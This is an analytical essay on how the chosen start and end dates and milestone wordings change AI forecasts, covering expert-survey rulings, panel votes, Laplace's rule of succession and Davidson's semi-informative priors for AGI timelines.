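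Atari is the only case where the stricter-sounding rule led to a success ruling that the others rejected. Agent57, a DeepMind program, beat the human benchmark on a standard set of Atari games in March 2020. In 2019, Zhang's team had worded the milestone as outperforming professional game testers on all Atari games, having learned each one from scratch. Alexander's summary of the 2016 version refers instead to the best human players, and Levermore's refers to professionals and all Atari games. The different wordings probably explain the conflict, because beating testers on a standard set doesn't show that a program can beat the best players or win at games outside the set. The success ruling is fair on the 2019 wording if "all Atari games" means the benchmark set, but it is not fair on Alexander's summary.

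The StarCraft ruling depended on the meaning of "the best". The 2016 description required a program to beat the best players at least half the time. AlphaStar, another DeepMind program, ranked in the top 0.15% of players on the European server in 2019. Levermore first took "the best" to mean professionals, whom AlphaStar had beaten more often than not, but then decided that it more naturally meant the very best players and ruled that the milestone was still open. AI Impacts published that ruling, but its study of how long programs take to cross the human range dates best-human StarCraft play to 2018, five years before the ruling.

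Levermore also changed his mind about explaining moves, on weaker evidence. ChatGPT had explained its moves in a game of chess with Alexander until it started making illegal ones. Levermore then played Scrabble with it and asked it to imagine watching Agent57 play an Atari game. It described the imagined play clearly, and he was "just about convinced". But the milestone covers any computer game that a machine plays well, and the explanation has to help a novice improve. Describing imagined moves shows that the model can write a plausible explanation, but not that the explanation is correct, so the earlier ruling that the milestone was open was safer.

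The disagreement about the essay turned out to be mostly about dates. Levermore had found a teacher who gave two ChatGPT history essays marks of 9 out of 20 or lower, and he reasoned that if a model had earned a high mark, somebody would have publicised it. Alexander then pointed him to essays by Microsoft's Bing chatbot. Levermore agreed that these probably passed, but kept his ruling because the chatbot had come out after his cut-off date.

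In the survey's description of the Python milestone, the system is "given only" a specification of a sorted list and some examples of lists being sorted. Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Impacts objected that language models train on huge amounts of published code, including the method they had to write. Levermore replied that the phrase describes what the system receives when someone sets it the task, just as a StarCraft program "given" a video of the screen may also have trained on other material. Levermore's reading fits the wording, but Stein-Perlman's fits the purpose better if the survey was meant to test whether a machine could work out a method for itself.

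Alexander's own list of met milestones changes within a single essay. His table grading the 2016 forecasts shows 11 milestones as met, but the one for the 2022 forecasts shows nine, with speech transcription and the 3D model listed as open again. He doesn't explain the change.

### Were the raters independent?

Levermore and Alexander ended up agreeing on 31 of the 32 milestones, but only after comparing notes, so their agreement is weaker support than two independent rulings would be. When Alexander read Levermore's post, he disagreed with five rulings: StarCraft, explaining moves, the essay, speech transcription and translation. Levermore gave way on StarCraft and explaining moves. Alexander gave way on transcription, after Levermore pointed out that the description specifies a typical person's accuracy, not a professional's, and on translation, though he remained unsure.

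The raw agreement also overstates how well they agreed, because it includes milestones that nobody thought had been met, such as robots winning a 5 km race or a program writing a bestseller. Among milestones that at least one of the two thought had been met, they initially agreed on 8 of 13 and eventually on 10 of 11, assuming that Alexander mentioned all his disagreements. The first figure is the better guide to how often two careful people will agree if they apply the same descriptions independently.

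The discussion improved some of the rulings by correcting a misreading of the transcription milestone, but it also means that their final lists count as little more than one opinion. There are also links to the people behind the survey. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, who worked on the 2019 survey, had also worked on the 2016 one. AI Impacts, which runs the surveys, published Levermore's post, and he thanked Stein-Perlman and Korzekwa, who both worked there, for comments on a draft. None of this suggests bias towards a particular answer, but it means that nobody unconnected to the survey has yet made a fully separate set of rulings to compare with these.

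### The forecast dates also vary

To score a forecast, raters need the date it predicted, and two analysts can get different dates from the same survey answers. The 2016 respondents gave even odds of success at Atari by 2026, according to Levermore, or by late 2033, according to Zhang and colleagues. For poker, Levermore's date is 2019 and Zhang and colleagues' is mid-2021. Machines reached the poker milestone in July 2019, so the respondents either had the right year or predicted a date about two years too late.

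The gap comes from how the analysts combined the answers. Half of the respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of success. The other half gave the chance of success within 10, 20 and 50 years. Both forms should give the same forecast, but people generally give later dates when the years are fixed for them. Levermore used only the fixed-probability answers and took their median. Zhang's team used both forms, fitted a curve to each person's three answers, and combined the curves. Their approach uses more of the data, but nobody knows which form of the question gives more accurate forecasts.

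### A milestone that experts put in the future

In the summer of 2022, AI Impacts repeated the survey with the 2016 wording and kept every milestone, including those that machines had already reached. Respondents gave even odds that a poker program good enough to win the World Series of Poker would exist by 2027. Pluribus, a program from Facebook and Carnegie Mellon University, had beaten top professionals at Texas hold 'em in 2019, including a former World Series champion, and all three judges that Alexander mentions agreed that it met the milestone. Respondents also gave even odds by 2025 for the Python code and for grouping unfamiliar images, both of which Alexander dates to 2021.

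Feasibility only requires that a top lab could, within a year, build a program able to win the poker tournament, and it is hard to see why the makers of Pluribus would have needed until 2027. A strict reader could still defend the poker answer because beating a champion is different from winning the tournament.

Alexander considers whether respondents assumed that nobody would ask about something already done. He tests this with five milestones that ChatGPT reached about three months after the survey closed. These were still open when people answered, so that assumption could not have misled them, yet respondents put them four to ten years away. He suggests that people choose a distance that sounds reasonable for a hard problem, whatever the year. The typical forecast date moved three years later over the six years between the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

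The answers support him. In his list of the 2022 forecasts, 16 of the 32 fall in 2027, exactly five years after the survey. In the 2016 survey, 15 of the 32 fell exactly ten years ahead. A respondent who writes "five years" for poker, laundry and the laws of physics in a virtual world is probably reporting a general feeling about difficulty. The 2027 figure for poker is therefore good evidence that many researchers had not checked whether Pluribus met the milestone, rather than that they had checked and decided it fell short.

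### Milestones still open in 2023

Three closely watched milestones were still open in all three rulings: matching the best entrants in the Putnam competition, an American university mathematics contest; winning a 5 km race with a legged robot; and folding laundry. Anyone who rules on them later will need the full descriptions, because the summaries use different standards, and a robot could meet an easier one years before a harder one. In Levermore's table, the robot has to beat "a human" over 5 km, while in Alexander's it has to beat the best humans. For laundry, Alexander's standard is the best humans, while the 2019 description's is the speed and quality of the median employee in a clothing shop.

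AI systems earned perfect scores at the school olympiad in July 2026, and the Putnam likewise consists of hard problems with known solutions. Under the feasibility rule, a rater could reasonably call Putnam success feasible on that evidence alone. A rater who requires that the success has been achieved and made public must find a marked Putnam entry and compare it with the best students' scores that year. The 2016 respondents gave even odds of success by 2051, and the 2022 respondents by 2027.

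Research mathematics is harder to judge. The 2019 description asks for a system that "routinely and autonomously" proves theorems fit for top journals and also comes up with the theorems. Gowers considered OpenAI's May 2026 refutation of the unit distance conjecture good enough for such a journal. But it was a single result, which doesn't show that the system can do this routinely, and the question came from Erdős. A rater who saw only a summary mentioning publishable proofs might well date the milestone to 2026.

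The 2023 survey added a milestone for solving long-standing open problems and gave the Millennium Prize problems as the example. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that respondents expected this to take 27 years, until 2050. The Riemann hypothesis was proved in November 2026, three years after the survey. A rater who requires the machine to work alone could still leave the milestone open, because Alpöge steered the machine.

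### All tasks and all occupations

The wording matters most for the largest goal. In 2016, Grace and colleagues asked most respondents when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked a smaller group when machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so a machine that can do every task can do every occupation, and the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks.

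| Survey | Even odds for all tasks | Even odds for all occupations | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

In all three surveys, it came out at least about seventy years later. Both questions tell respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* lists possible explanations for the gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations, but doesn't establish the cause. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People who answered about occupations had first estimated when four particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, would be automated, and named a job that they thought would be among the last. Working through examples may have made full automation seem further away. Some respondents may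 also have thought of physical work only when asked about occupations, or have dated the point at which employers would replace people, despite being told not to.

Zhang and colleagues gave most of their 2019 respondents an easier goal than the 2016 survey had used, but the forecast date barely changed. Machines had to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them, with no condition on cost, and respondents gave even odds of this by 2060. The 2016 goal covered every task, and the 2016 answers, processed by the same method, gave even odds by 2058. The two surveys had different respondents, and views may have shifted between them, but an easier goal should not have received a later date without some reason for pessimism.

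If forecast dates barely change with the difficulty of the goal, but shift by seventy years when the question asks about "occupations" instead of "tasks", an analyst should not treat either date as a considered estimate for AGI. Researchers may know their own specialty well and still have no settled view on when AGI will arrive.

### Letting a panel decide

A panel can judge whether a vague milestone has been achieved without first defining it. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and experienced forecasters, counts AGI as having arrived when most panel members agree that it exists. This rule needs neither a test nor a single trusted judge, and it works even if the members would never agree on a definition.

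If members stay convinced once they say "yes", the panel's date is roughly the median of their individual dates. If five members would be convinced in 2026, 2028, 2031, 2045 and never, a majority forms in 2031. Neither the first member convinced nor the one who is never convinced can decide the result alone. If the rule required four votes out of five, the date would be 2045, so the rule has to specify the size of the majority.

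A panel can also correct individual errors if its members judge separately. If each of 11 people has a 70% chance of ruling correctly on a well-defined milestone, the majority is right about 92% of the time. If ten of them follow the eleventh, the majority is right 70% of the time. Levermore and Alexander show how quickly raters' rulings can converge once they start talking to each other.

The 2022 poker answers are the best evidence against the rule. At least half of the respondents who dated that milestone did not give it even odds of being achieved until 2027 or later, so a vote among them would probably have failed three years after three judges could have unanimously ruled it achieved. The vote would have reflected how far the news had spread and how closely people had read the description. Members of an AGI panel would follow the subject more closely than respondents to a 12-minute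 survey, but their date would still be delayed while opinion caught up, or could be too early if a dramatic announcement convinced them before they had checked it.

A forecast of such a panel's date predicts when its members will believe that AGI has arrived, and a headline that gives it as the year AGI arrives leaves this out. Some members may also think that the panel will never agree. If the panel gives a 70% chance that a majority will ever form, and a median year of 2050 if it does, the chance of a majority by 2050 is only 35%. Reporting 2050 as the even-odds date overstates that chance by 15 percentage points. The survey figures similarly assume that human-level AI will eventually exist. Zhang and colleagues point out that the curves they fit to each person's answers always reach 100%, although some respondents may believe it never will.

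A panel can reduce these faults by showing its members the evidence and the full wording, then collecting written rulings before any discussion. Publishing each member's first answer next to the final vote would let readers see how much of the agreement existed before the discussion.

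## How the choice of dates changes a forecast

Disputes about dates matter to a forecaster only to the extent that they change the forecast. To show how much they can change it, the table gives two pairs of dates for each of five well-documented goals: chess, draughts, the new theorem that Simon predicted, driverless cars and the mathematics olympiad. The first pair combines the earliest start that names the task with the strictest achievement so far, and the second combines the latest start with the most lenient achievement.

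| Goal | Earliest start | Strictest end so far | Years | Latest start | Most lenient end | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Babbage's memoir, 1864 | Top engine rating, 2006 | 142 | Fredkin Prize, 1980 | Deep Blue's match win, 1997 | 17 |
| Draughts | Strachey's first attempt, 1951 | Proof of perfect play, 2007 | 56 | Strachey's first game, 1952 | Win over Nealey, 1962 | 10 |
| New theorem | Simon's talk, 1957 | Unit distance result, 2026 | 69 | Publication of the talk, 1958 | Four-colour theorem, 1976 | 18 |
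| Driverless cars | Futurama exhibit, 1939 | Paid public rides, 2020 | 81 | DARPA's announcement, 2002 | Desert race, 2005 | 3 |
| Olympiad | Grand Challenge, 2019 | Perfect scores, 2026 | 7 | Grand Challenge, 2019 | Gold-level score, 2025 | 6 |
| Median | | | 69 | | | 10 |
| Mean | | | 71 | | | 10.8 |

The simplest way to turn durations into a forecast is to assume a constant yearly rate of success, as Bergal's curve for the conjectures does. That rate, *r*, is one divided by the mean duration, and the chance of success within ten years is 1 − e^(−10*r*). The first set of dates gives a rate of 1.4% a year and a 13% chance of success within ten years, while the second gives 9.3% a year and a 60% chance.

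Neither number is a forecast of anything, because five met goals are an illustration and not a sample.

Three of these goals are still open under readings stricter than those in the strict column. No car drives wherever and whenever a person can, no machine has both proposed and proved a major theorem, and nobody has shown that a system met the Grand Challenge's 2019 terms. If those three are treated as censored, only chess and draughts count as met. If the rate is constant, its best estimate is the number of goals met divided by the total years of waiting, including the years spent on open goals. That is 2 divided by 361, or about 0.6% a year, which lowers the ten-year chance from 13% to 5%.

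### Holding the goals fixed

Most of the gap between 13% and 60% comes from letting the goal change along with the date. For example, Babbage did not propose beating the world champion, and a desert race tests a different goal from a taxi service. The next table gives each goal one meaning and uses only dates that fit it.

| Goal | Longest duration | Shortest duration |
|---|---|---|
| Outplay the best people at chess | 49 (1957 to 2006) | 17 (1980 to 1997) |
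| Outplay the best people at draughts | 45 (1951 to 1996) | 42 (1952 to 1994) |
| Prove a new theorem | 69 (1957 to 2026) | 38 (1958 to 1996) |
| Run a taxi service with no one at the wheel | 33 (1987 to 2020) | 33 (1987 to 2020) |
| Score at gold level in the olympiad | 6 (2019 to 2025) | 6 (2019 to 2025) |
| Mean | 40.4 | 27.2 |

The ten-year chance is now 22% using the longest durations and 31% using the shortest. The remaining differences are real disagreements, such as whether the 1996 Robbins proof was important enough to satisfy Simon's wording, but they affect the forecast much less.

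With only five goals, chance matters more than the remaining choice of dates. Even if the five were a random draw from goals that machines reach at a constant rate, and the longest durations were exactly right, the 95% interval for the true mean would run from about 20 years to 124. The probability of reaching a goal within ten years could then be anywhere from 8% to 40%. An analyst with five goals should settle what each one means and then look for more goals rather than work out whether chess took 40 years or 49.

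### Laplace's rule for a goal still open

A base rate from past goals doesn't account for how long the new goal has already gone unmet. The oldest method that does is the rule of succession, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised to estimate how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen every day so far.

For an unmet goal, the rule treats each year as a trial with some fixed but unknown chance of success. Before the first trial, every value of that chance from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. After *n* failed years, the chance of success next year works out at 1/(*n* + 2), and the chance of another failure at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). To find the chance that the next *N* years all fail, the analyst multiplies:

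(*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) × (*n* + 2)/(*n* + 3) × … × (*n* + *N*)/(*n* + *N* + 1)

Each numerator after the first cancels the denominator before it, so the product is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *N* + 1). The chance of at least one success is 1 minus this, or *N*/(*n* + *N* + 1).

If we set aside OpenAI's suggestion that Astra had already brought AGI, then by the end of 2026 there have been 70 failed years since the Dartmouth workshop of 1956, and the chance of success in the next ten is 10/81, or about 12%. Someone could argue instead that serious progress began in 2012, when AlexNet showed what large neural networks could do. That leaves 14 failed years, and the chance is 10/25, or 40%.

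The date at which the chance reaches one half changes even more. Under the rule, reaching it takes *n* + 1 more years, so the date is 2097 for the 1956 start and 2041 for the 2012 start.

A start date of 2026 would leave no failed years, so the rule would give a 91% chance of AGI within ten years. An analyst who knew only that the work had just begun should not be that confident. The late start raises the forecast only because it discards evidence against a very optimistic starting assumption.

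### Davidson's four inputs

Davidson (2021) starts from this complaint in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a forecast he wrote for Open Philanthropy. He asks what it would be reasonable to believe if you had gone into isolation in 1956 and each year heard only how much research effort and computing power were going into AI, and that AGI had not arrived.

Laplace's rule, applied at the time of the Dartmouth workshop, gives a 50% probability of AGI within a year and 91% within ten years, although ambitious research projects hardly ever succeed in their first year. This early optimism still raises later forecasts, because the 64 failures by the end of 2020 only partly offset it. The forecast also depends on the arbitrary choice of one year as the length of a trial. The probability of AGI in the first decade would be 83% with two-year trials and 99% with one-month trials.

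Davidson keeps the idea of repeated trials and replaces Laplace's fixed assumptions with four inputs:

- The first-trial probability is the chance that the first trial succeeds. Laplace's rule sets it at 1/2, and Davidson's central value is 1/300 for a trial of one year.
- The number of virtual successes controls how quickly failures lower the estimate. One is Laplace's value, and fewer make the estimate drop faster.
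- The regime start-time is the date from which failures count.
- The trial definition says what one trial is, such as a calendar year or a given increase in research effort.

With one virtual success and a first-trial probability of 1/*m*, the chance of success in the next *N* trials after *n* failures is *N*/(*m* + *n* + *N* − 1). Laplace's rule is the case *m* = 2. At the end of 2020, with *m* = 300 and 64 failures, the chance of AGI in the 16 years to 2036 was 16/379, or 4.2%. *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* mistakenly gives 4% as the first-trial probability, which would make the chance of AGI by 2036 15%.

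Davidson chose a first-trial probability of 1/300 mainly by looking at how long other ambitious goals took, so his choice depends partly on how those goals were dated. He lists 11 technologies and scientific aims that research fields set out to achieve, with a median completion time of 75 years. Taken at face value, that median implies a first-trial probability of 1/76 and a 10% chance of AGI by 2036. He lowers this probability substantially because the list contains only successes. He also uses AI Impacts' conjectures, whose half-life of 117 years gives roughly 1/170, but he considers them the least informative comparison.

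Davidson wants a start date such that failure to build AGI before it is very little evidence about the chances afterwards. He picks 1956 because the field of AI began then, with AGI among its central aims. He also tests 2000, roughly when computing power comparable with the brain's first became affordable; 1945, for the first digital computer; and 1650, roughly when philosophers began trying to represent rational thought in symbols. The table gives the chance of AGI by 2036, as of the end of 2020. The first row applies Laplace's rule, and the others give Davidson's estimates.

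| First-trial probability | Start in 2000 | Start in 1956 | Start in 1945 | Start in 1650 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 43% | 20% | 17% | 4.1% |
| 1/50 | 19% | 12% | 11% | 3.7% |
| 1/100 | 12% | 8.9% | 8.4% | 3.3% |
| 1/300 | 4.8% | 4.2% | 4.1% | 2.3% |
| 1/1000 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.2% |

The start date matters a great deal in the top row and hardly at all in the bottom one. If you expected AGI to take centuries, a few extra decades of failure are no surprise, so counting them makes little difference. For 2026, a first-trial probability of 1/300 gives a ten-year chance of 2.6% from a 1956 start and 3.1% from a 2012 start, instead of 12% and 40%.

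The number of virtual successes matters even less. An analyst who began with a yearly chance of 1/100 and then saw 50 failures would lower it to 1/150 with one virtual success, or to 1/200 with half of one. Davidson prefers values between a half and one, and the choice moves the forecast by less than three percentage points. His *Report on Semi-Informative Priors* ranks the first-trial probability as the most important input and puts the start date below the trial definition and the forecasts of research effort and computing power.

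That ranking is fair if the analyst chooses the inputs separately, but people rarely will. Someone who thinks that serious work on AGI began in 2012 usually thinks so because the earlier methods had no real prospect and the new ones do, which is also a reason for a high first-trial probability. Both choices raise the forecast. Davidson's forecast rises from 4% to 12% when he combines a first-trial probability of 1/100 with a start in 2000, but only to 4.8% with the late start alone.

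After weighing several versions, he gave AGI an 8% chance by 2036, within a range of 1% to 18%. Adding the assumption that AGI did not arrive by the end of 2025 lowers the 8% to 4.6%. He meant these as starting points, since the framework deliberately ignores how capable current systems are and how fast they are improving. That omission matters more in 2026 than it did in 2021, and the 4.6% does not reflect AI progress over the last five years.

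### Does counting effort make the start date matter less?

Counting years gives 1957, when few people worked on AI, the same weight as 2020. If the analyst counts research effort or computation instead, the early years should add almost nothing to the total, so it should hardly matter whether the start date is early enough to include them.

Moving the start back before 1956 lowers the forecast, and the size of the drop depends on how the earlier years are weighted. If the start is 5000 BC and every year counts as a full trial, the chance by 2036 is 0.23%, even with a first-trial probability of 1/50. But progress was far slower in ancient times, so Davidson also weights each year by world population, economic growth or technological progress. The 7,000 years before 1956 then count as between 139 and 220 trials. With these weights and a first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance by 2036 is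 about 3%, compared with 4.2% from a 1956 start.

It fails when the start date is moved forward. Davidson defines a research trial as a 1% increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI so far, so a field that grows at a steady percentage has the same number of trials every year. American research grew by about 4.3% a year, and he calibrates the forecast so that growth at that pace gives the same result as counting calendar years. He estimates that AI research grows at about 11% a year, so each calendar year counts as roughly two and a half years at the 4.3% pace.

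| Inputs | Trial | Start in 1956 | Start in 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central | Calendar year | 4% | 5% |
| Central | Research effort | 8% | 10% |
| High | Calendar year | 9% | 12% |
| High | Research effort | 15% | 25% |

The start date now matters more. In ordinary years, the 64 years to 2020 count as about 160 failures under the central inputs. Starting in 2000 removes about 110 of them, compared with 44 when a trial is a calendar year.

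The starting point has the same effect when trials are measured in computation. Davidson counts each 1% increase in the computation used for the largest AI system so far as one trial. His early starting point is the amount of computation that one dollar bought in 1956. Between then and GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020, the price of computation fell by a factor of about 100 billion and spending rose to about $4.6 million, which together make about 4,100 trials. His late starting point is the computation needed to run a human brain for two weeks, because he reasons that developers would need at least that much to test an AGI. By his estimate, GPT-3 used about 300 times that amount, which makes about 570 trials. The late start leaves out six-sevenths of the failed trials and raises one of his computation-based forecasts from about 12% to about 17%.

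Counting research effort instead of years would make the start date matter little if each researcher-year counted as one trial, however many came before it. In a field growing at 11% a year, about 88% of all the effort up to 2020 came after 2000, so starting in 2000 would discard only an eighth of the trials. Davidson rejects this definition because it ignores diminishing returns, making the millionth researcher-year as likely to produce AGI as the first. He also objects that it concentrates the probability in a narrow range of years, which fits badly with deep uncertainty about how hard AGI is. His reasons are good, but they rest on a view of how research works, not on any record of AI. Until that view is settled, switching to counting effort doesn't resolve the argument about start dates.

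### Is there a first trial?

Some critics of the approach deny that there is a clear-cut first trial, as with electric lighting. Humphry Davy made materials glow with electric current in the early 1800s, other inventors patented bulbs decades before Thomas Edison, and Edison's laboratory then tested thousands of possible filaments. The first trial could be Davy's experiment, the first patent or Edison's first filament. The chance of producing a cheap, lasting bulb was close to zero in Davy's time and high by the end of Edison's search, so it is wrong to assume the same chance for every trial.

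Davidson's mathematics gives a good answer to the first half of this objection, about where to begin. An analyst who starts at 1/300 and sees 64 failures ends up with the same beliefs as one who starts at 1/364. The "first trial" is just a convenient point at which to state an opinion, so historians don't have to find it. Someone unsure when AI research began could state a chance for 2021 directly. But to choose that chance they would probably look at how long past goals took, and measuring that requires start dates.

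The second half, about the fixed chance, is harder to answer. Davidson tested models in which AGI needs several achievements, so the chance of success starts near zero and rises. He kept the chance of AGI within the first hundred years of effort the same across models. The chance of AGI by 2036 is 4.2% with one achievement, 5.4% with two and 6.9% with a hundred. After a few decades the models differ by less than a factor of two, which is small compared with the uncertainty in the first-trial probability.

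The models give such similar forecasts partly because none of them uses information about how many achievements remain. Anyone who thinks they know what is still missing has a reason not to use these models, and in 2026 that includes many people who think little remains and many who think much does. The critics are right that a fixed chance of success describes an invention's history poorly, but it is a tolerable way to represent the uncertainty of someone who knows only that the invention hasn't happened.

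A vague end date is a more serious problem for the framework than a vague start date. Davidson admits that his judgements would probably not change if the milestone's definition were slightly easier or harder to meet. The forecast would then stay the same even though the date of the event it predicts would shift by years.

### Putting a range of dates into the estimate

When the records show only that an event happened between two dates, the analyst can use that range in the calculation instead of guessing a year. Statisticians call such an event interval censored.

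With a constant yearly rate *r*, the chance that a goal is still open after *a* years is e^(−*ra*), and the chance that machines reach it between years *a* and *b* is e^(−*ra*) − e^(−*rb*). Each goal contributes the expression that matches its record, and a goal with an exact duration of *t* years contributes *r*e^(−*rt*). The analyst multiplies the contributions together and chooses the rate that makes the product largest, which is the rate that makes the records most likely.

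Take three invented goals. A took exactly 20 years. Machines reached B at some point between 10 and 30 years after somebody posed it. C is still open after 40. The product is

*r*e^(−20*r*) × (e^(−10*r*) − e^(−30*r*)) × e^(−40*r*)

and it is largest when *r* is about 2.5% a year, which gives a ten-year chance of 22%. If the analyst had guessed 10 years for B, the chance would have been 25%, and a guess of 30 would have made it 20%. In this example the midpoint, 20 years, gives almost the same answer as the interval. The interval is still the better choice, because it needs no guess and the margin of error widens slightly to reflect the missing record. It helps more when the range is wide, or when it begins at zero, as it does for the Go programs that reached beginner level within 19 years of the first attempt. A version of the Kaplan–Meier estimate also accepts intervals, without assuming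 a constant rate.

When rival dating rules give different durations, such as 17 or 49 years for chess, the analyst can give each rule a weight and average the forecasts, since an interval can't represent a choice between rules. Davidson does this with start dates, giving early ones 85% of the weight and late ones 15% in his central estimate. He then adjusts the weights based on how well each version of the model predicted the failures so far.

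That adjustment needs care when a version starts late. Suppose an analyst in 2026 gives equal weight to Laplace's rule with a 1956 start and with a 2012 start. The simple average of the two ten-year forecasts for AGI is 26%. With the 1956 start, the chance of 70 failures in a row was 1 in 71. The 2012 start assumes AGI was impossible before 2012, so it counts only the 14 failures since then, which had a chance of 1 in 15. Adjusting for these chances gives the 2012 start 83% of the weight and raises the average to 35%.

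The arithmetic is correct, but the 2012 version does well mainly because its author already knew that the earlier decades had failed to produce AGI. Nobody at Dartmouth would have proposed 2012 as the first year in which success was possible. An analyst should therefore give such a start date a low initial weight, and should have a reason for choosing it other than that AGI hadn't arrived by then.

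### Matching the past goals to the new one

In this kind of forecast, the durations of past goals help set the first-trial probability, and the start date of the new goal sets the number of failures. An analyst can easily date the past goals by one rule and the new goal by another without noticing.

With one virtual success, a first-trial probability of 1/*m* gives a 50% chance of success within *m* − 1 years. For the five goals, the median of 69 years in the first table gives a first-trial probability of 1/70, and the median of 10 years gives 1/11. The next table gives the chance of AGI within ten years of the end of 2026 for each combination.

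| How the analyst dated the past goals | AGI counted from 1956 | AGI counted from 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest start, strictest end (median 69 years) | 6.7% | 10.8% |
| Latest start, most lenient end (median 10 years) | 11.1% | 29.4% |

The two mixed combinations both give about 11%, which could reassure someone who tried both, but the agreement is a coincidence. The top right cell includes all the decades when hardly anyone was working on the past goals, but leaves out AGI's early decades. The bottom left cell includes AGI's 70 years, but uses late start dates for the past goals. Only the other two cells use comparable start dates, and their results differ by a factor of more than four.

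The remedy is to date past goals by the same rule that will date the goal in the forecast. Davidson comes close to this principle when he insists that the first-trial probability needs a fresh estimate whenever the definition of a trial changes. The same reasoning applies to both the date a goal was posed and the date it was achieved.

The forecasting question usually determines which end date to use, as it does for the bank that fears a first break-in. Under Davidson's cost condition for AGI, a past goal should count as achieved when a machine could do the task at an ordinary price, which for chess means 2006 rather than 1997. If the forecast will resolve when most members of a panel agree that the goal has been met, each past goal should be dated to when most experts agreed, which for poker seems to have been years after the deciding match.

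The principle fails when one of the goals has no date under the chosen rule. AGI has no agreed test, so it can't be matched with past goals timed from their first agreed tests. Champion-level draughts has no users, so it has to be left out of any set where the end date is dependable use. Most available dates for past dangerous abilities are announcement dates.

Sometimes a rule dates both goals, but the dates don't mean the same thing. If chess and AGI are both counted from their first statements, chess starts with Simon's prediction, which named an opponent and a deadline, while AGI starts with the Dartmouth proposal, which was vague. In contrast, a goal posed today because it looks nearly within reach may be achieved soon afterward, as with the olympiad forecast that came true in six months. It is fairer to compare such a goal with others posed at a similar stage, whichever rule dates them.

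Dating goals consistently also doesn't fix the choice of goals, since the list can still favour those that machines reached. Davidson suggests collecting technologies that people predicted between about 1850 and 1920, choosing those that seemed wildly ambitious at the time, and finding out what share were achieved. Such a list would at least have start dates that nobody picked with the outcome in mind.
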